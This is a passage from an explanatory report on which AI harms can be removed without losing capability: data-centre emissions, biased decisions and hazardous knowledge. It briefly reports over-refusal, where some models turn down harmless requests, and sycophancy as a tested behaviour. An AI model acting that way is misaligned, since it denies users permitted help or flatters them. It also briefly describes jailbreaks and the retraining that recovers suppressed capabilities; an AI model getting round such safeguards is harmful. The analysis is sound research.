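# AI harms that can be removed as by-products and AI risks tied to general capability

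## What makes a harm a by-product, and how to test for it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause very different kinds of harm. Data centres use electricity and add to carbon emissions. Software that screens job applicants or loan requests can favour one group over another. Language models that answer questions and carry out tasks can help a malicious user as readily as an honest one. These harms differ in size, in who bears them, and in how much of the useful service would be lost by removing them.

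A *by-product harm* is one that engineers can greatly reduce while leaving the useful service almost unchanged, as a power station can clean its smoke and still sell the same electricity. A *capability-entangled risk* comes from the same ability that makes the system useful, so reducing it makes the system less useful. Skill at finding software flaws, for example, helps both the person repairing a program and the person attacking it. Often the ability is *general capability*, the shared factor behind a model's scores on many different tests of knowledge and reasoning. A harm that comes from this factor grows whenever developers improve the product.

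Whether a harm is a by-product or tied to general capability determines which remedies are available. A regulator can require a filter for a by-product harm and leave customers with nearly the same product. For a risk tied to general capability, the regulator has to choose between weakening the product, limiting who can use it, and accepting the risk. Many real harms are mixtures, so one has to ask which parts are by-products and which are tied to capability.

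### Joint production

Economists call a cost an *externality* when it falls on people who took no part in the deal that caused it. Pollution is the textbook example. It usually results from *joint production*, in which one process yields several outputs and the firm wants only some of them. A coal-fired power station, for example, produces electricity, ash, sulphur dioxide and carbon dioxide from the same coal.

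*A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry* (Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf, 2001) describes two ways pollution falls when a firm must pay for each unit of it. The first is the substitution effect, in which the firm lowers its pollution per unit of output by switching to a cleaner fuel, adding a scrubber (a device that washes pollutants out of flue gas), or changing how it disposes of waste. The second is the output effect, in which the firm's costs rise, so it charges more, customers buy less, and it produces fewer units.

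Under *variable proportions*, the harm per unit of service can fall, so a producer can reduce total harm by making the service cleaner as well as by providing less of it. Under *fixed proportions*, each unit of service carries a constant amount of harm, so only providing less service reduces it, and a tax on the product has the same effect as a tax on the pollution. Sulphur and carbon emissions from coal plants illustrate the two cases. A ton of coal contains little sulphur, so a plant can scrub it out and dispose of the residue. The carbon all goes into the air when the coal burns, and Fullerton and colleagues judged in 2001 that scrubbing it would leave so much solid waste that disposal would be prohibitively expensive.

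In that example, carbon per unit of fuel is fixed, but carbon per unit of electricity can fall a long way, because wind turbines also make electricity. Whether proportions are fixed therefore depends on what one counts as the service, and this is also true of AI. A firm that wants help with tax returns can do without virology, whereas virology is the service a vaccine developer wants.

Economists had often taken fixed proportions for granted. Tybout (1972), in *Public Investment Criteria for Water Oriented Recreation in the Lake Erie Basin*, a project report that reprints his journal article on pricing pollution, counted this among the basic flaws in the theory of the day. One of his examples is J. E. Meade's orchard, whose blossom feeds a neighbour's bees. Meade had in effect assumed that nectar comes as a constant multiple of apples, N = kA, so that nobody can have more nectar without more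 apples. Tybout instead wrote a polluting firm's output as a function of the pollution it emits, its labour and its capital:

X = F(P, L, C)

The firm can now reduce pollution by using more labour and capital or by producing less. The slope ∂X/∂P is the output it loses for each unit of pollution it cuts when labour and capital stay the same. That lost output multiplied by the product's price is the cost to the firm of the last unit of abatement. In Tybout's equilibrium, this cost equals the price of pollution.

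The equation applies to AI with little change if X stands for useful performance and P for harm. The slope then becomes the *cost of removal*, which is the useful performance, money or access lost for each further unit of harm removed. Under Meade's assumption there is no such slope, only the constant k.

### A worked example

Suppose a service is worth 100 to its users and does harm of 60 to other people, so its net value is 40. A filter that costs 4 and removes 90% of the harm leaves harm of 6, and the net value rises to 100 − 4 − 6 = 90. Now suppose that no filter exists and harm falls only with output. Halving the output halves the harm to 30, but it also halves the value to users to 50. The net value drops to 20, so people as a whole are worse off.

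The filter would be worth using at any cost below 54, the value of the harm it removes. At a cost of 50, it would still raise the service's net value from 40 to 44. But the filter would then use up half of what the service is worth. The harm would be worth removing but not cheap to remove, so it would be odd to call it a by-product.

The cost of removing each unit of harm also rises. The first filter removes 54 units of harm for 4, or about 0.07 per unit. Suppose a second filter costs 12 and catches 5 of the remaining 6 units, or 2.4 per unit. Adding it would lower the net value from 90 to 83. A harm can therefore be only partly a by-product, as in this example, where the last tenth isn't worth the cost of removing.

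The halving example assumes that every unit of output is worth the same, but the last units are usually worth least. Let q be output as a share of its present level, and let the service be worth 100(2q − q²), which is still 100 at full output. Harm is still 60q. Halving output now gives a net value of 75 − 30 = 45, slightly more than the 40 at full output. The best choice is to cut output by 30%, which gives 91 − 42 = 49. So cutting output somewhat can help under fixed proportions, provided the least valuable uses go first. The gain is 9, compared with 50 from the filter.

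### The climate comparison

Some comparisons between AI and climate change use the same reasoning. One example is Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a blog post written soon after a call for a six-month pause in AI development. The blogger argues that each problem has a wide range of effects with a single source. Heat waves, drought and rising seas all follow from greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, while misinformation, job losses and a possible loss of human control all follow from rising AI capability. The remedies people could see at first were drastic in both cases. For climate change, the remedy was to use far less energy, and for AI, it was to stop developing advanced models.

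Solar panels cost roughly 400 times as much in 1975 as when the post appeared. Once clean power could compete on price, a country could cut its carbon without cutting its electricity. In Tybout's terms, the proportion of carbon to electricity had changed from fixed to variable. The blogger hopes that better techniques may lighten the burden for AI too, but doubts that safe systems will ever outcompete unsafe ones economically, and suggests that limits on nuclear proliferation may be the better model.

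The weak point in this argument is the assumption that all harms arise from capability. Electricity use and unfair loan decisions do not obviously do so, and whether a given harm does can be measured.

In the study of world politics, the book chapter *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence* also pairs the two subjects, presenting both as changes that people make from inside the systems they alter. For that reason, it rejects the word "externality" for environmental costs. The objection has some force for capability-entangled risks, which are hardly external to the activity that produces them. It doesn't affect the calculation for the filter, which only requires that someone bears the harm.

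### Sorting by capability, sorting by failure

Most catalogues of AI risk don't sort harms by whether they can be removed without reducing general capability. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) groups them to suit people who write technical standards, under headings such as model development, evaluation, deployment, cybersecurity and impacts. It also cites the AI Risk Repository, which has one taxonomy by cause and another by domain.

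The European Union's AI Act comes closer to sorting by capability. According to Gipiškis and colleagues, the Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Act therefore uses *compute*, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, as a proxy for capability.

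Other writers sort risks by what goes wrong. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to analysing the most extreme risks, lists hazards and failure modes such as proxy misspecification, in which a system pursues a faulty stand-in for the goal its makers intended. It also divides risks by scope, into those of the single system, the organisation that operates it, and society at large.

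Failures correspond only loosely to by-product harms, and capabilities only loosely to entangled ones. The categories seem to match because a system that does its job badly looks repairable, while one that does its job well for someone who misuses it does not. But electricity use is neither a failure nor a capability, and some failures fade as models improve while others get worse, with no way to tell which from the name of the failure.

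### Three questions

Three questions make the sorting testable:

1. Does the harm rise with general capability across models?
2. How much useful performance do developers lose when they take it out?
3. Does it stay out when the model gets documents, tools or further training, or when a stronger model takes its place?

A harm is clearly a by-product if it has little connection with capability, can be removed with little loss of capability, and does not return. A risk that is clearly entangled with capability shows the opposite pattern on all three tests. The tests have to be used together because any one of them can mislead on its own.

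### Correlation with capability: a study from 2024

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how scores on a large set of safety tests correlate with general capability. The title means passing off general progress as progress in safety, and the paper looks for the tests that make this easy.

They began with 26 chat models, that is, models which had been through *post-training*, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, after the large first stage of *pretraining* on text. They collected each model's scores on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning and arranged them in a matrix B with one row per model and one column per test. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test would dominate merely because its scores spread widely. Then they applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination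 of columns along which the rows differ most. With PC₁ for that set of weights, the capability score of model i is

Capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variance among the chat models. Mixtral 8x22B, a large open model of the time, scored 4.85, and the very small Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

They then reversed the scales of safety tests where necessary, so that a higher score always meant a safer model, and computed each test's Spearman correlation with the capability score. This correlation is 100% if the models rank in the same order on both scales and −100% if the order is reversed. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%.

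| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | no stereotyped guess where the text leaves the answer open | −37.3% |
| CrowS-Pairs | fewer stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | less difference between groups in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| BBQ, disambiguated questions | the right answer where the text settles it | 76.8% |
| TruthfulQA | fewer common misconceptions | 81.2% |
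| Sycophancy | less repetition of the user's own opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, chemistry | less knowledge of use for chemical weapons | −81.1% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | less knowledge of use for cyberattacks | −86.0% |
| WMDP, biology | less knowledge of use for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Capability and fairness showed little correlation on the three main bias tests. With 26 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 39% in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of the three does. Several of the models were also closely related, so there were fewer than 26 independent observations.

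By contrast, more capable models showed more hazardous knowledge on WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). The correlations with training compute were just as strong, from −83% to −91%. Some of this is close to built in, because WMDP tests specialised knowledge and the capability score includes tests of medical and general knowledge. Models that do well on one should also tend to do well on the other. Ren and colleagues skipped the usual arguments for and against on this topic because they thought the negative correlation was obvious.

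Whether bias appears tied to general capability can depend on how it is measured. The bias benchmark BBQ has two halves. In one, the passage settles the question, so the score depends on reading comprehension, and its correlation with capability is 76.8%. In the other, the passage leaves the question open, so the score reflects what the model assumes about people, and the correlation is weakly negative. The correlation for Winogender, another bias test, is 75.6%.

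Ren and colleagues found the same split in measures of calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among chat models, the Brier score, a common measure, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root mean squared calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a refinement term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, so a more accurate model can get a better Brier score without being better calibrated. Testing whether a harm rises with capability therefore requires a measure of harm that is not mainly a measure of capability.

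These results are old by the standards of the field. The strongest models in the sample were open models from early 2024, and developers have since changed both the models and how they train them. Ren and colleagues anticipated such changes and advised developers to reassess these correlations regularly as new training techniques came in.

### Why a correlation cannot show that a harm is permanent

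Suppose ten coal-fired power stations have no scrubbers, and the more electricity a station makes, the more sulphur it emits. The rank correlation between the two is 100%. If every station then fits a scrubber that removes 90% of its sulphur, the correlation is still 100%, because the order of the stations has not changed. A rank correlation doesn't measure the amount of harm or how steeply it rises.

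If only the large stations had fitted scrubbers, the correlation would have fallen or changed sign. It reflects how producers have behaved so far. If none of the developers in a sample has tried to keep a subject out of training, we would expect a strong correlation between capability and knowledge of that subject, but it doesn't show what would have happened if they had tried. Ren and colleagues saw the WMDP result as evidence that the benchmark is a good yardstick for methods that suppress hazardous knowledge, because making a model bigger does not by itself bring progress on it.

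Hendrycks and Mazeika give a measured example involving anomaly detection, the ability to notice that an input is unlike anything in the training data. Across ordinary image classifiers, the more accurate ones were better at anomaly detection, but some methods improved it with hardly any change in accuracy. The example concerns image models, and the property that rose with capability was a good one rather than a harm. It shows that a property can be separated from capability in principle, but not what separating any other property would require.

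A harm can correlate only weakly with capability and still be hard to remove. If every model in a sample is biased to about the same degree, bias will not correlate with capability, and the reason might be that nobody knows how to get rid of it. In the 2024 study, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards) correlated only weakly with capability, at −28% to −43% depending on the attack, yet few people would call jailbreaks an easy problem.

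### What removal costs

To find out how much general ability a model loses when a harm is removed, researchers have to apply the remedy to one model and measure both the harm and general ability before and after. Comparing different models will not show this. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe two ways to improve a model A. Model B is safer and no more capable, while model C is both safer and more capable. They call the gain in ability a *capabilities externality* and ask safety researchers to report both safety and capability, which are the same two measurements needed to test a remedy for a harm.

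The average score can hide the loss. If a model loses 40 points in virology and nothing elsewhere on an exam that weights fifty subjects equally, its average falls by 0.8 points. Most readers of a results table would overlook that drop, even though the model is ruined for virologists. An honest account of the loss therefore reports the results in the subjects closest to what developers removed, and the effect on people who work in them.

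Other losses never appear in exam scores. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should treat capability control, meaning hard limits on what a system can do, as a goal separate from alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. They conjecture that these limits cause most of the performance loss in post-training, and they cite over-refusal, in which some models turn down harmless requests. This is hard to confirm because developers pursue both goals in the same stage of training, which makes the two losses difficult to tell apart.

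Safeguards around a model also take time to run. One technique traces how much each document in the model's input influenced the answer, so that untrusted text cannot trigger a sensitive action. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the tracing can take longer than producing the answer.

### Whether it stays out

A scrubber keeps working when the coal gets better, but safeguards against harmful AI capabilities are less durable. Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish *removal* of a capability from *suppression*, which leaves the capability in the model but stops it from showing. Training a model to refuse, or to prefer the answers that human raters prefer, mostly suppresses capabilities, and people who can train the model further have recovered the suppressed behaviour.

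Unlearning is training meant to make a model forget chosen material, but several studies have found traces from which the knowledge can re-emerge. Excluding the material from the training data is the most thorough method, though it works only if developers find nearly all of it. Even then, a capable model can put together a dangerous procedure from harmless facts that stayed in the data or from documents that a user supplies.

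Testing whether a harm is a by-product means trying to bring it back after it has been removed. A tester gives the model the relevant papers, connects it to a search engine, trains it further on a small set of examples, and records how much effort it took. The result is more often a measure of that effort than a yes or a no. Siddiqui and colleagues say that current tests often miss capabilities that further training would bring out, and that nobody can yet certify a capability as absent.

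Some critics hold that knowledge in large models is so diffuse and interconnected that nobody can remove the dangerous part without damaging general reasoning. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that removal is difficult but argue that making the knowledge harder to recover is still worthwhile, since most realistic attackers have limited means. That seems right where harm is roughly proportional to the number of attackers. It is less reassuring where one well-funded group could do most of the damage, and recovery probably gets easier as models become better at reasoning from the knowledge they have left.

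### Removal and gating

*Removal* makes a system lack an ability or a harmful tendency. *Gating* leaves the ability in the model and restricts who may use it, or for what. By these definitions, refusal training is gating because the model keeps the ability, even though the training changes the model. Filters on questions and answers, checks on customers' identity, and rules about which tools a model may use are also gating.

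Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow a rough equation from safety engineering that helps to distinguish removal from gating: risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability. A chemical plant can lower the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, lower exposure by building far from any town, and lower vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. Removal reduces the hazard, whereas gating reduces only exposure, so the hazard is still there if the gate fails.

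Whether removal or gating is better depends on who needs the ability. Removal takes it from everyone, including vaccine researchers. Gating lets researchers keep it if the provider can recognise them, but users who fail the check or give up on the paperwork lose access. Siddiqui and colleagues regard limits outside the model as a primary line of defence for *agents*, AI systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction, because a rule that blocks access to a bank account can hold whatever the model does. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, they consider control over the training data the most robust defence, because users can delete a filter.

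Suppose the provider in the earlier example, whose service is worth 100 and causes 60 in harm, limits the dangerous function to vetted customers. Excluding everyone else loses 15 of the service's value, vetting costs 5, and the harm falls by 80%, to 12. The net value is 100 − 15 − 5 − 12 = 68, compared with 40 for doing nothing and 90 for the filter. If thieves copy the model or attackers learn to pass the vetting, the full harm of 60 returns while the lost value and vetting costs remain, so the net value is 20. If there is a 50% chance of that happening, the expected net value is 44, only slightly more than doing nothing.

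## Electricity use and emissions of data centres

Language models run in data centres, which are buildings full of servers that draw electricity day and night. If power stations burn coal or gas to supply them, every answer a model gives adds a little carbon dioxide (CO₂) to the air. Of all the harms AI causes, this one is closest to ordinary pollution. It can be written as a product of four factors:

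emissions = answers given × compute per answer × electricity per unit of compute × carbon per unit of electricity

Providing fewer answers reduces the service. Using less compute per answer can also make the service worse, because models often give better answers when they use more compute. Emitting less carbon per unit of electricity does not change what the user receives.

The electricity used per answer is the compute per answer multiplied by the electricity per unit of compute. Suppose a service uses 0.3 watt-hours (Wh) per answer and gives a billion answers a day. It needs 300,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day, which emits 120 tonnes of CO₂ on a grid that emits 400 g per kWh. Running the service on a grid that emits 50 g per kWh would cut this to 15 tonnes without changing the answers.

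### Electricity per answer

The 0.3 Wh is a round number, but Google has measured the electricity its Gemini assistant uses. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) added up the power drawn by the machines that run Gemini, the spare machines kept ready for busy periods, and the buildings' cooling and other overhead, then divided by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh, of which the AI chips took 0.14, the ordinary processors and memory 0.06, idle machines 0.02 and the buildings 0.02. The result depends heavily on what is included, as counting only the busy chips in Google's most efficient data centres would have given 0.10 Wh. At 0.24 Wh, the service in the example emits 96 tonnes a day on the dirtier grid and 12 on the cleaner one.

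Other companies have published similar figures. OpenAI gives 0.34 Wh for an average query and Microsoft researchers give 0.31 Wh for a median prompt. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) uses all three only as a rough check on its own model, because the companies do not disclose exactly what kinds of request they counted or how they served them.

Independent estimates used to differ far more. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates of the electricity AI tasks use and adjusted them to cover the same parts of the system. The 33 estimates for a short chat answer ranged from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh, a factor of 100. The five for ChatGPT, Gemini or a typical large commercial service ranged from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh.

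Much of the remaining spread in estimates comes from laboratory tests that run models less efficiently than companies do. Commercial services keep their chips busy by processing many requests together, which is called batching. According to *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), estimates that leave out batching and similar techniques are 4 to 20 times too high.

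However, a median is unsuitable for calculating a total. Elsworth and colleagues chose it to describe a typical user, because a few very demanding prompts pull the average up, but those prompts still add to total electricity use. If nine prompts in ten use 0.24 Wh and the tenth uses 4.7 Wh, which is Bahi's estimate for a model that reasons at length before it answers, the average is 0.69 Wh. The example service would then emit about 274 tonnes a day on the dirtier grid instead of 96.

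### Compute per answer

The electricity a query uses grows roughly in line with the length of the output, including any reasoning that the user never sees. A chat answer is short. Bahi's estimates for longer work are much higher, and much less certain:

| Task | Electricity (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Multiple of a short chat answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 1 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 3.6 |
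| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 14 |
| One short video | 124 | 4.3–944 | 360 |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 440 |

Nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning figure come from one modelling study. One analyst calculated the agent figure from logs of his own use and an assumed amount of electricity per token (a word or piece of a word). An agent rereads its notes and files at every step, and most of the range for agents comes from not knowing how much electricity this takes, because no company discloses it.

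For a fixed kind of task, though, compute per answer has fallen quickly. Elsworth and colleagues report that the median Gemini prompt used 33 times less electricity in May 2025 than a year before. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. Some newer models use only a small part of their network for each request, and others are small models trained using larger ones. Google says that its more compact number formats do not compromise the quality of responses, but this is its own assessment. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which compiles energy statistics for governments, reports the same trend across the industry. Its summary, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, puts the fall in electricity per AI task at a factor of ten or more each year.

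### Chips and cooling

Electricity use per unit of compute has fallen more slowly. According to Elsworth and colleagues, Google's data centres deliver over six times as much computing per unit of electricity as they did five years earlier, or about 43% more each year.

Cooling offers less room for improvement. Engineers measure its efficiency with *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), the electricity a whole data centre uses divided by the electricity its computers use. The lowest possible PUE is 1. Google's average is 1.09, and the studies in Bahi's database assume 1.12 for Microsoft, 1.14 for Amazon and 1.27 for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. An operator that went from 1.27 to 1.09 would save 14% of its electricity. Google could save at most 8%, even if its data centres needed no cooling.

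### Carbon per unit of electricity

Two standard ways of counting carbon give very different results for the same data centre. *Location-based* accounting uses the emissions of the grid that supplies the data centre. *Market-based* accounting credits the company for clean power it has contracted to buy, even if that power enters the grid somewhere else. In 2024, Google's electricity emissions were 345 g of CO₂ per kWh under location-based accounting and 94 g under market-based accounting.

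A billion answers a day at 0.24 Wh each produce 83 tonnes of emissions a day by the location-based method and 23 tonnes by the market-based method, which Elsworth and colleagues use throughout. The lower figure reflects a real cut to the extent that Google's purchases led to clean power stations that would not otherwise have been built. Where they did not, Google has only claimed clean power that other customers were already using. Between 2023 and 2024, Google's market-based figure fell by 30%, from 135 to 94 g per kWh, while its location-based figure fell by 6%, from 366 to 345 g per kWh.

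Making the chips and servers also causes emissions, which remain however clean the electricity is. Elsworth and colleagues estimate these, together with a few smaller direct sources, at 0.010 g per median prompt. That is 10 tonnes a day for the example service, nearly as much as the 12 tonnes from its electricity on the 50 g grid. Manufacturers would have to clean up their factories and suppliers to reduce these emissions.

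How operators will power new data centres depends heavily on where they build. Common Dreams' *Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers Set to Rise by 70% by 2030*, a news article on the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, reports that the agency expects gas to supply about 60% of the electricity for American data centres in 2030, coal about half in China, and renewables about 70% in the European Union. Developers in the United States plan about 180 gigawatts (GW) of new gas plants for data centres. The power source does not follow from a model's capabilities, since the same model can run in any of these places.

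### The totals

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to IEA figures reported in Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. In 2025 they used 485 TWh, up 17%, while world electricity demand grew by 3%. These figures cover every kind of data centre, including those that store email and stream films. The IEA estimates that consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025.

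In April 2025 the IEA projected that data centres would use 945 TWh in 2030, and a year later it raised this to 950 TWh. Its November 2026 outlook gives 1,000 TWh and attributes about 75% of the increase to AI facilities, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Growth from 485 to 1,000 TWh in five years is almost 16% a year. Shortages of memory chips, chip packaging and power equipment hold the projection down, so demand could grow faster if suppliers catch up. Gartner, a market-research firm that Bahi cites, gives a lower figure for 2025 (447 TWh) and a higher one for 2030 (over 1,200 TWh).

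Emissions should grow more slowly than electricity use. If data centres use twice as much electricity by 2030 and emit 70% more carbon, emissions per kWh will fall by about 15%, far less than the seven-eighths cut in the example. In the IEA's earlier projection, data-centre emissions reach about 350 million tonnes a year by 2035, or about 2% of global electricity-sector emissions.

The Grantham Institute, a climate research centre at the London School of Economics, quotes a much larger estimate in *What direct risks does AI pose to the climate and environment?* (2025). It puts *additional* emissions by 2035 at 400 million to 1.6 billion tonnes, and even the low end exceeds the IEA's entire total. Forecasts that far ahead depend on guesses about how people will use AI and which power stations utilities will build.

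### The rebound effect

When a service becomes more efficient, it usually becomes cheaper, and people use more of it. The *rebound effect* is the part of the expected saving lost to this extra use. Suppose a service uses 100 MWh a day and engineers halve the electricity per answer. If use stays the same, the saving is 50 MWh. If cheaper answers lead people to ask for 40% more, the service uses 70 MWh, so 20 of the expected 50 MWh are lost, a rebound of 40%. If use rises by 150%, the service uses 125 MWh, more than before the improvement.

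A simple formula shows where the line falls. Let e be the electricity per answer, and assume that the price of an answer moves in proportion to e. Let ε be the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Use is then proportional to e^(−ε), and total electricity E is that use multiplied by e:

E ∝ e^(1−ε)

Greater energy efficiency lowers total electricity use if ε, the elasticity of demand for AI answers with respect to efficiency, is below 1, and raises it if ε is above 1. With the 33-fold efficiency gain that Google reported, if ε = 0.5, people ask for 5.7 times as many answers and total electricity use falls to 17% of its previous level. If ε = 1.2, they ask for 66 times as many answers and total electricity use doubles.

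Total electricity use alone is not enough to estimate ε, because use also grows for reasons that have little to do with efficiency, such as better models and more people hearing about them. The best evidence is indirect. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that electricity per task is falling fast while the number of users and the share of demanding uses are rising. Large AI companies reported that their active users tripled in about a year. If consumption by AI data centres rose by half over the same period, electricity per user fell by about half, while electricity per task fell by 90% or more. Each user would then have been getting about five times as much work from the machines. This estimate is crude, because the user and electricity figures cover different groups of companies and the electricity figure includes training, but it suggests that heavier use offset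 much of the efficiency gain.

The electricity AI uses varies greatly with what people ask it to do. To compare habits, Bahi calculates that one watt-hour a day for each of a billion people is an average draw of about 42 megawatts. A billion chat answers a day need only about 14 megawatts, a trivial amount for the world's grids. If a billion people each gave a coding agent ten tasks a day and asked twenty short questions, the average draw would be about 63 gigawatts, nearly as much as that of all the world's data centres in 2026. Bahi offers this scenario as an illustration, not a prediction.

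Clean electricity cuts carbon more reliably than efficiency does, because it causes a smaller rebound in use. Lowering emissions from 400 to 50 g per kWh does not make answers much cheaper, so it gives people little reason to ask for more. Even if use grows for other reasons, it would have to grow eightfold before emissions returned to their old level.

### Why electricity is harder to remove than carbon

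So far, developers have mostly had to use more compute to make models more capable, which is why the EU's AI Act can use training compute as a proxy for capability. Reasoning models extend this link from training to everyday use, since they use about 14 times as much electricity per answer as chat models.

Electricity use can still be separated from capability. A developer that only wants to keep offering last year's service can do so with a fraction of last year's electricity. But most large developers want a better service, so they put the savings into larger models and longer answers. Asianet Newsable reports that the potential capacity of 93 AI data centres tracked by the IEA grew tenfold in 24 months, to 17 GW in September 2026. When finished, they should reach about 50 GW. At full capacity all year, they would use about 438 TWh, more than all the world's data centres combined used in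 2024.

If a government capped electricity for AI, it would also slow the growth of capability, which some people would welcome for other reasons. Requiring clean electricity would affect capability only through the money and time that clean power takes.

### Water, air and household bills

People who live near a data centre can suffer harms that cleaner electricity elsewhere does not reduce. The LSE Grantham Institute reports that xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, which runs on gas turbines, emits an estimated 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which harm people's lungs and nearby plants and wildlife. Buying wind power in another state would lower xAI's market-based carbon figure but would not make the air in Memphis cleaner. A regulator can address the pollution directly by limiting the turbines' emissions, a remedy similar to the sulphur scrubber, though the Institute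 notes that some companies appear to be avoiding the rules.

Many data centres evaporate water to cool their machines. Elsworth and colleagues estimate 0.26 millilitres for the median prompt, about five drops. At that rate, a billion prompts a day would evaporate 260 cubic metres. Earlier estimates, which counted different things, were 10 to 50 millilitres per answer. Even a small average can be a large problem in a dry district, because a large data centre takes its water from local supplies in one place. Google says its new data centres in areas of high water stress will use air cooling instead. Removing the harm this way raises the electricity bill, because air cooling uses more electricity than water cooling.

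Data centres can also raise household electricity bills. A utility has to build power lines and substations before a new data centre opens, based on the developer's forecast of demand. Data centres also tend to ask for larger connections than they need at first, because operators fill them with servers gradually. When demand falls short of the forecast, the utility may, if regulators agree, recover the cost from its other customers (Faivre and Cen, 2026, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*). Households can then pay more without using more electricity. The utility AEP Ohio told households to expect an increase of $27 in June 2025, partly because of data centres.

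The IEA points out that in places with spare power stations, a large and steady new customer can make electricity cheaper for everyone by spreading the fixed costs over more units. Prices rise where supply is already tight and the new customer needs new equipment.

### Ohio, Virginia and Texas

Ohio's utilities commission has addressed the forecasting problem directly with a tariff that requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Suppose a developer reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40. If it paid only for what it used, other customers could end up paying for the other 60. Under the tariff, the developer pays for 85, leaving at most 15 for others to cover. The rule also gives developers a reason not to reserve power for projects they may never build. Faivre and Cen report that critics have pointed to flaws in the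 protection. The 12-year limit also means that other customers may still face the remaining cost if the equipment takes longer to pay off.

Virginia's lawmakers approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use, which Faivre and Cen believe is the first of its kind in the United States. The tax rewards more efficient chips, cooling and models, and the state could use the money to help households or strengthen the grid. It is a weak way to cut carbon emissions, because a data centre that runs on wind pays the same per kWh as one that runs on gas. It may also lead companies to build in states without the tax.

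Texas paused grid approvals in 2026. Planned data centres there, as in Northern Virginia, would need far more power than the grid can supply at its peak, though the IEA expects that developers will never build some of them. A pause gives a utility time to find out which projects are serious, but developers who cannot get a connection may build their own gas plants. According to the IEA, slow connections have already pushed developers across the United States towards on-site gas. These plants have to be 30% to 70% larger than the demand they serve to cope with breakdowns and sudden swings in load. The agency suggests connecting data centres sooner if they agree to use less power when the grid is under strain. Batteries could make that easier.

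It is too early to tell how much any of the three measures has helped households. None of them reduces carbon per unit of electricity, which operators can cut without changing the service. Clean power can remove nearly all the carbon emissions from running a model, though it costs money and sometimes adds waiting time. Users cannot undo this reduction by retraining the model. The evidence for the reduction is strong in principle, but Google's own figures show that clean-power contracts can far exceed the clean power the grid actually supplies. Emission limits and air cooling can remove much of the local damage, and fair tariffs can keep the cost of new equipment off household bills. Electricity use is a mixed case. Developers can cut it steeply for a service of fixed quality, but so far they have used most of the savings to make more capable systems and serve more people.

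## Biased decisions

Hospitals, employers and lenders use software to help decide who gets extra care, an interview or a loan. Bias is harder to separate from the software's output than carbon emissions are, because removing it changes the decisions some people get. A data centre can switch to cleaner electricity without changing the output. Whether these organisations can make their decisions fairer without making them less accurate depends on where the bias comes from.

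### A health-care algorithm that predicted spending

Many American health systems use algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined a widely used one. It calculated a risk score from a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. Patients in the top 3% qualified for the extra help automatically, and doctors received a prompt to consider enrolling anyone above the 55th percentile.

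At the same score, Black patients had more chronic illnesses, higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the top group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The cause was the *target*, the quantity a model learns to predict. The programme was meant for people with great health needs, but the algorithm predicted the next year's medical spending. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient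 to reach the same predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues point to likely reasons for the lower spending, such as poverty, distrust of doctors, and doctors who treat Black patients differently. A more capable model would have had the same fault, because the lower spending was real and the algorithm had learned it correctly.

The researchers then trained three new models in the same way on the same data, changing only the target. For each, they looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

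| Target | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
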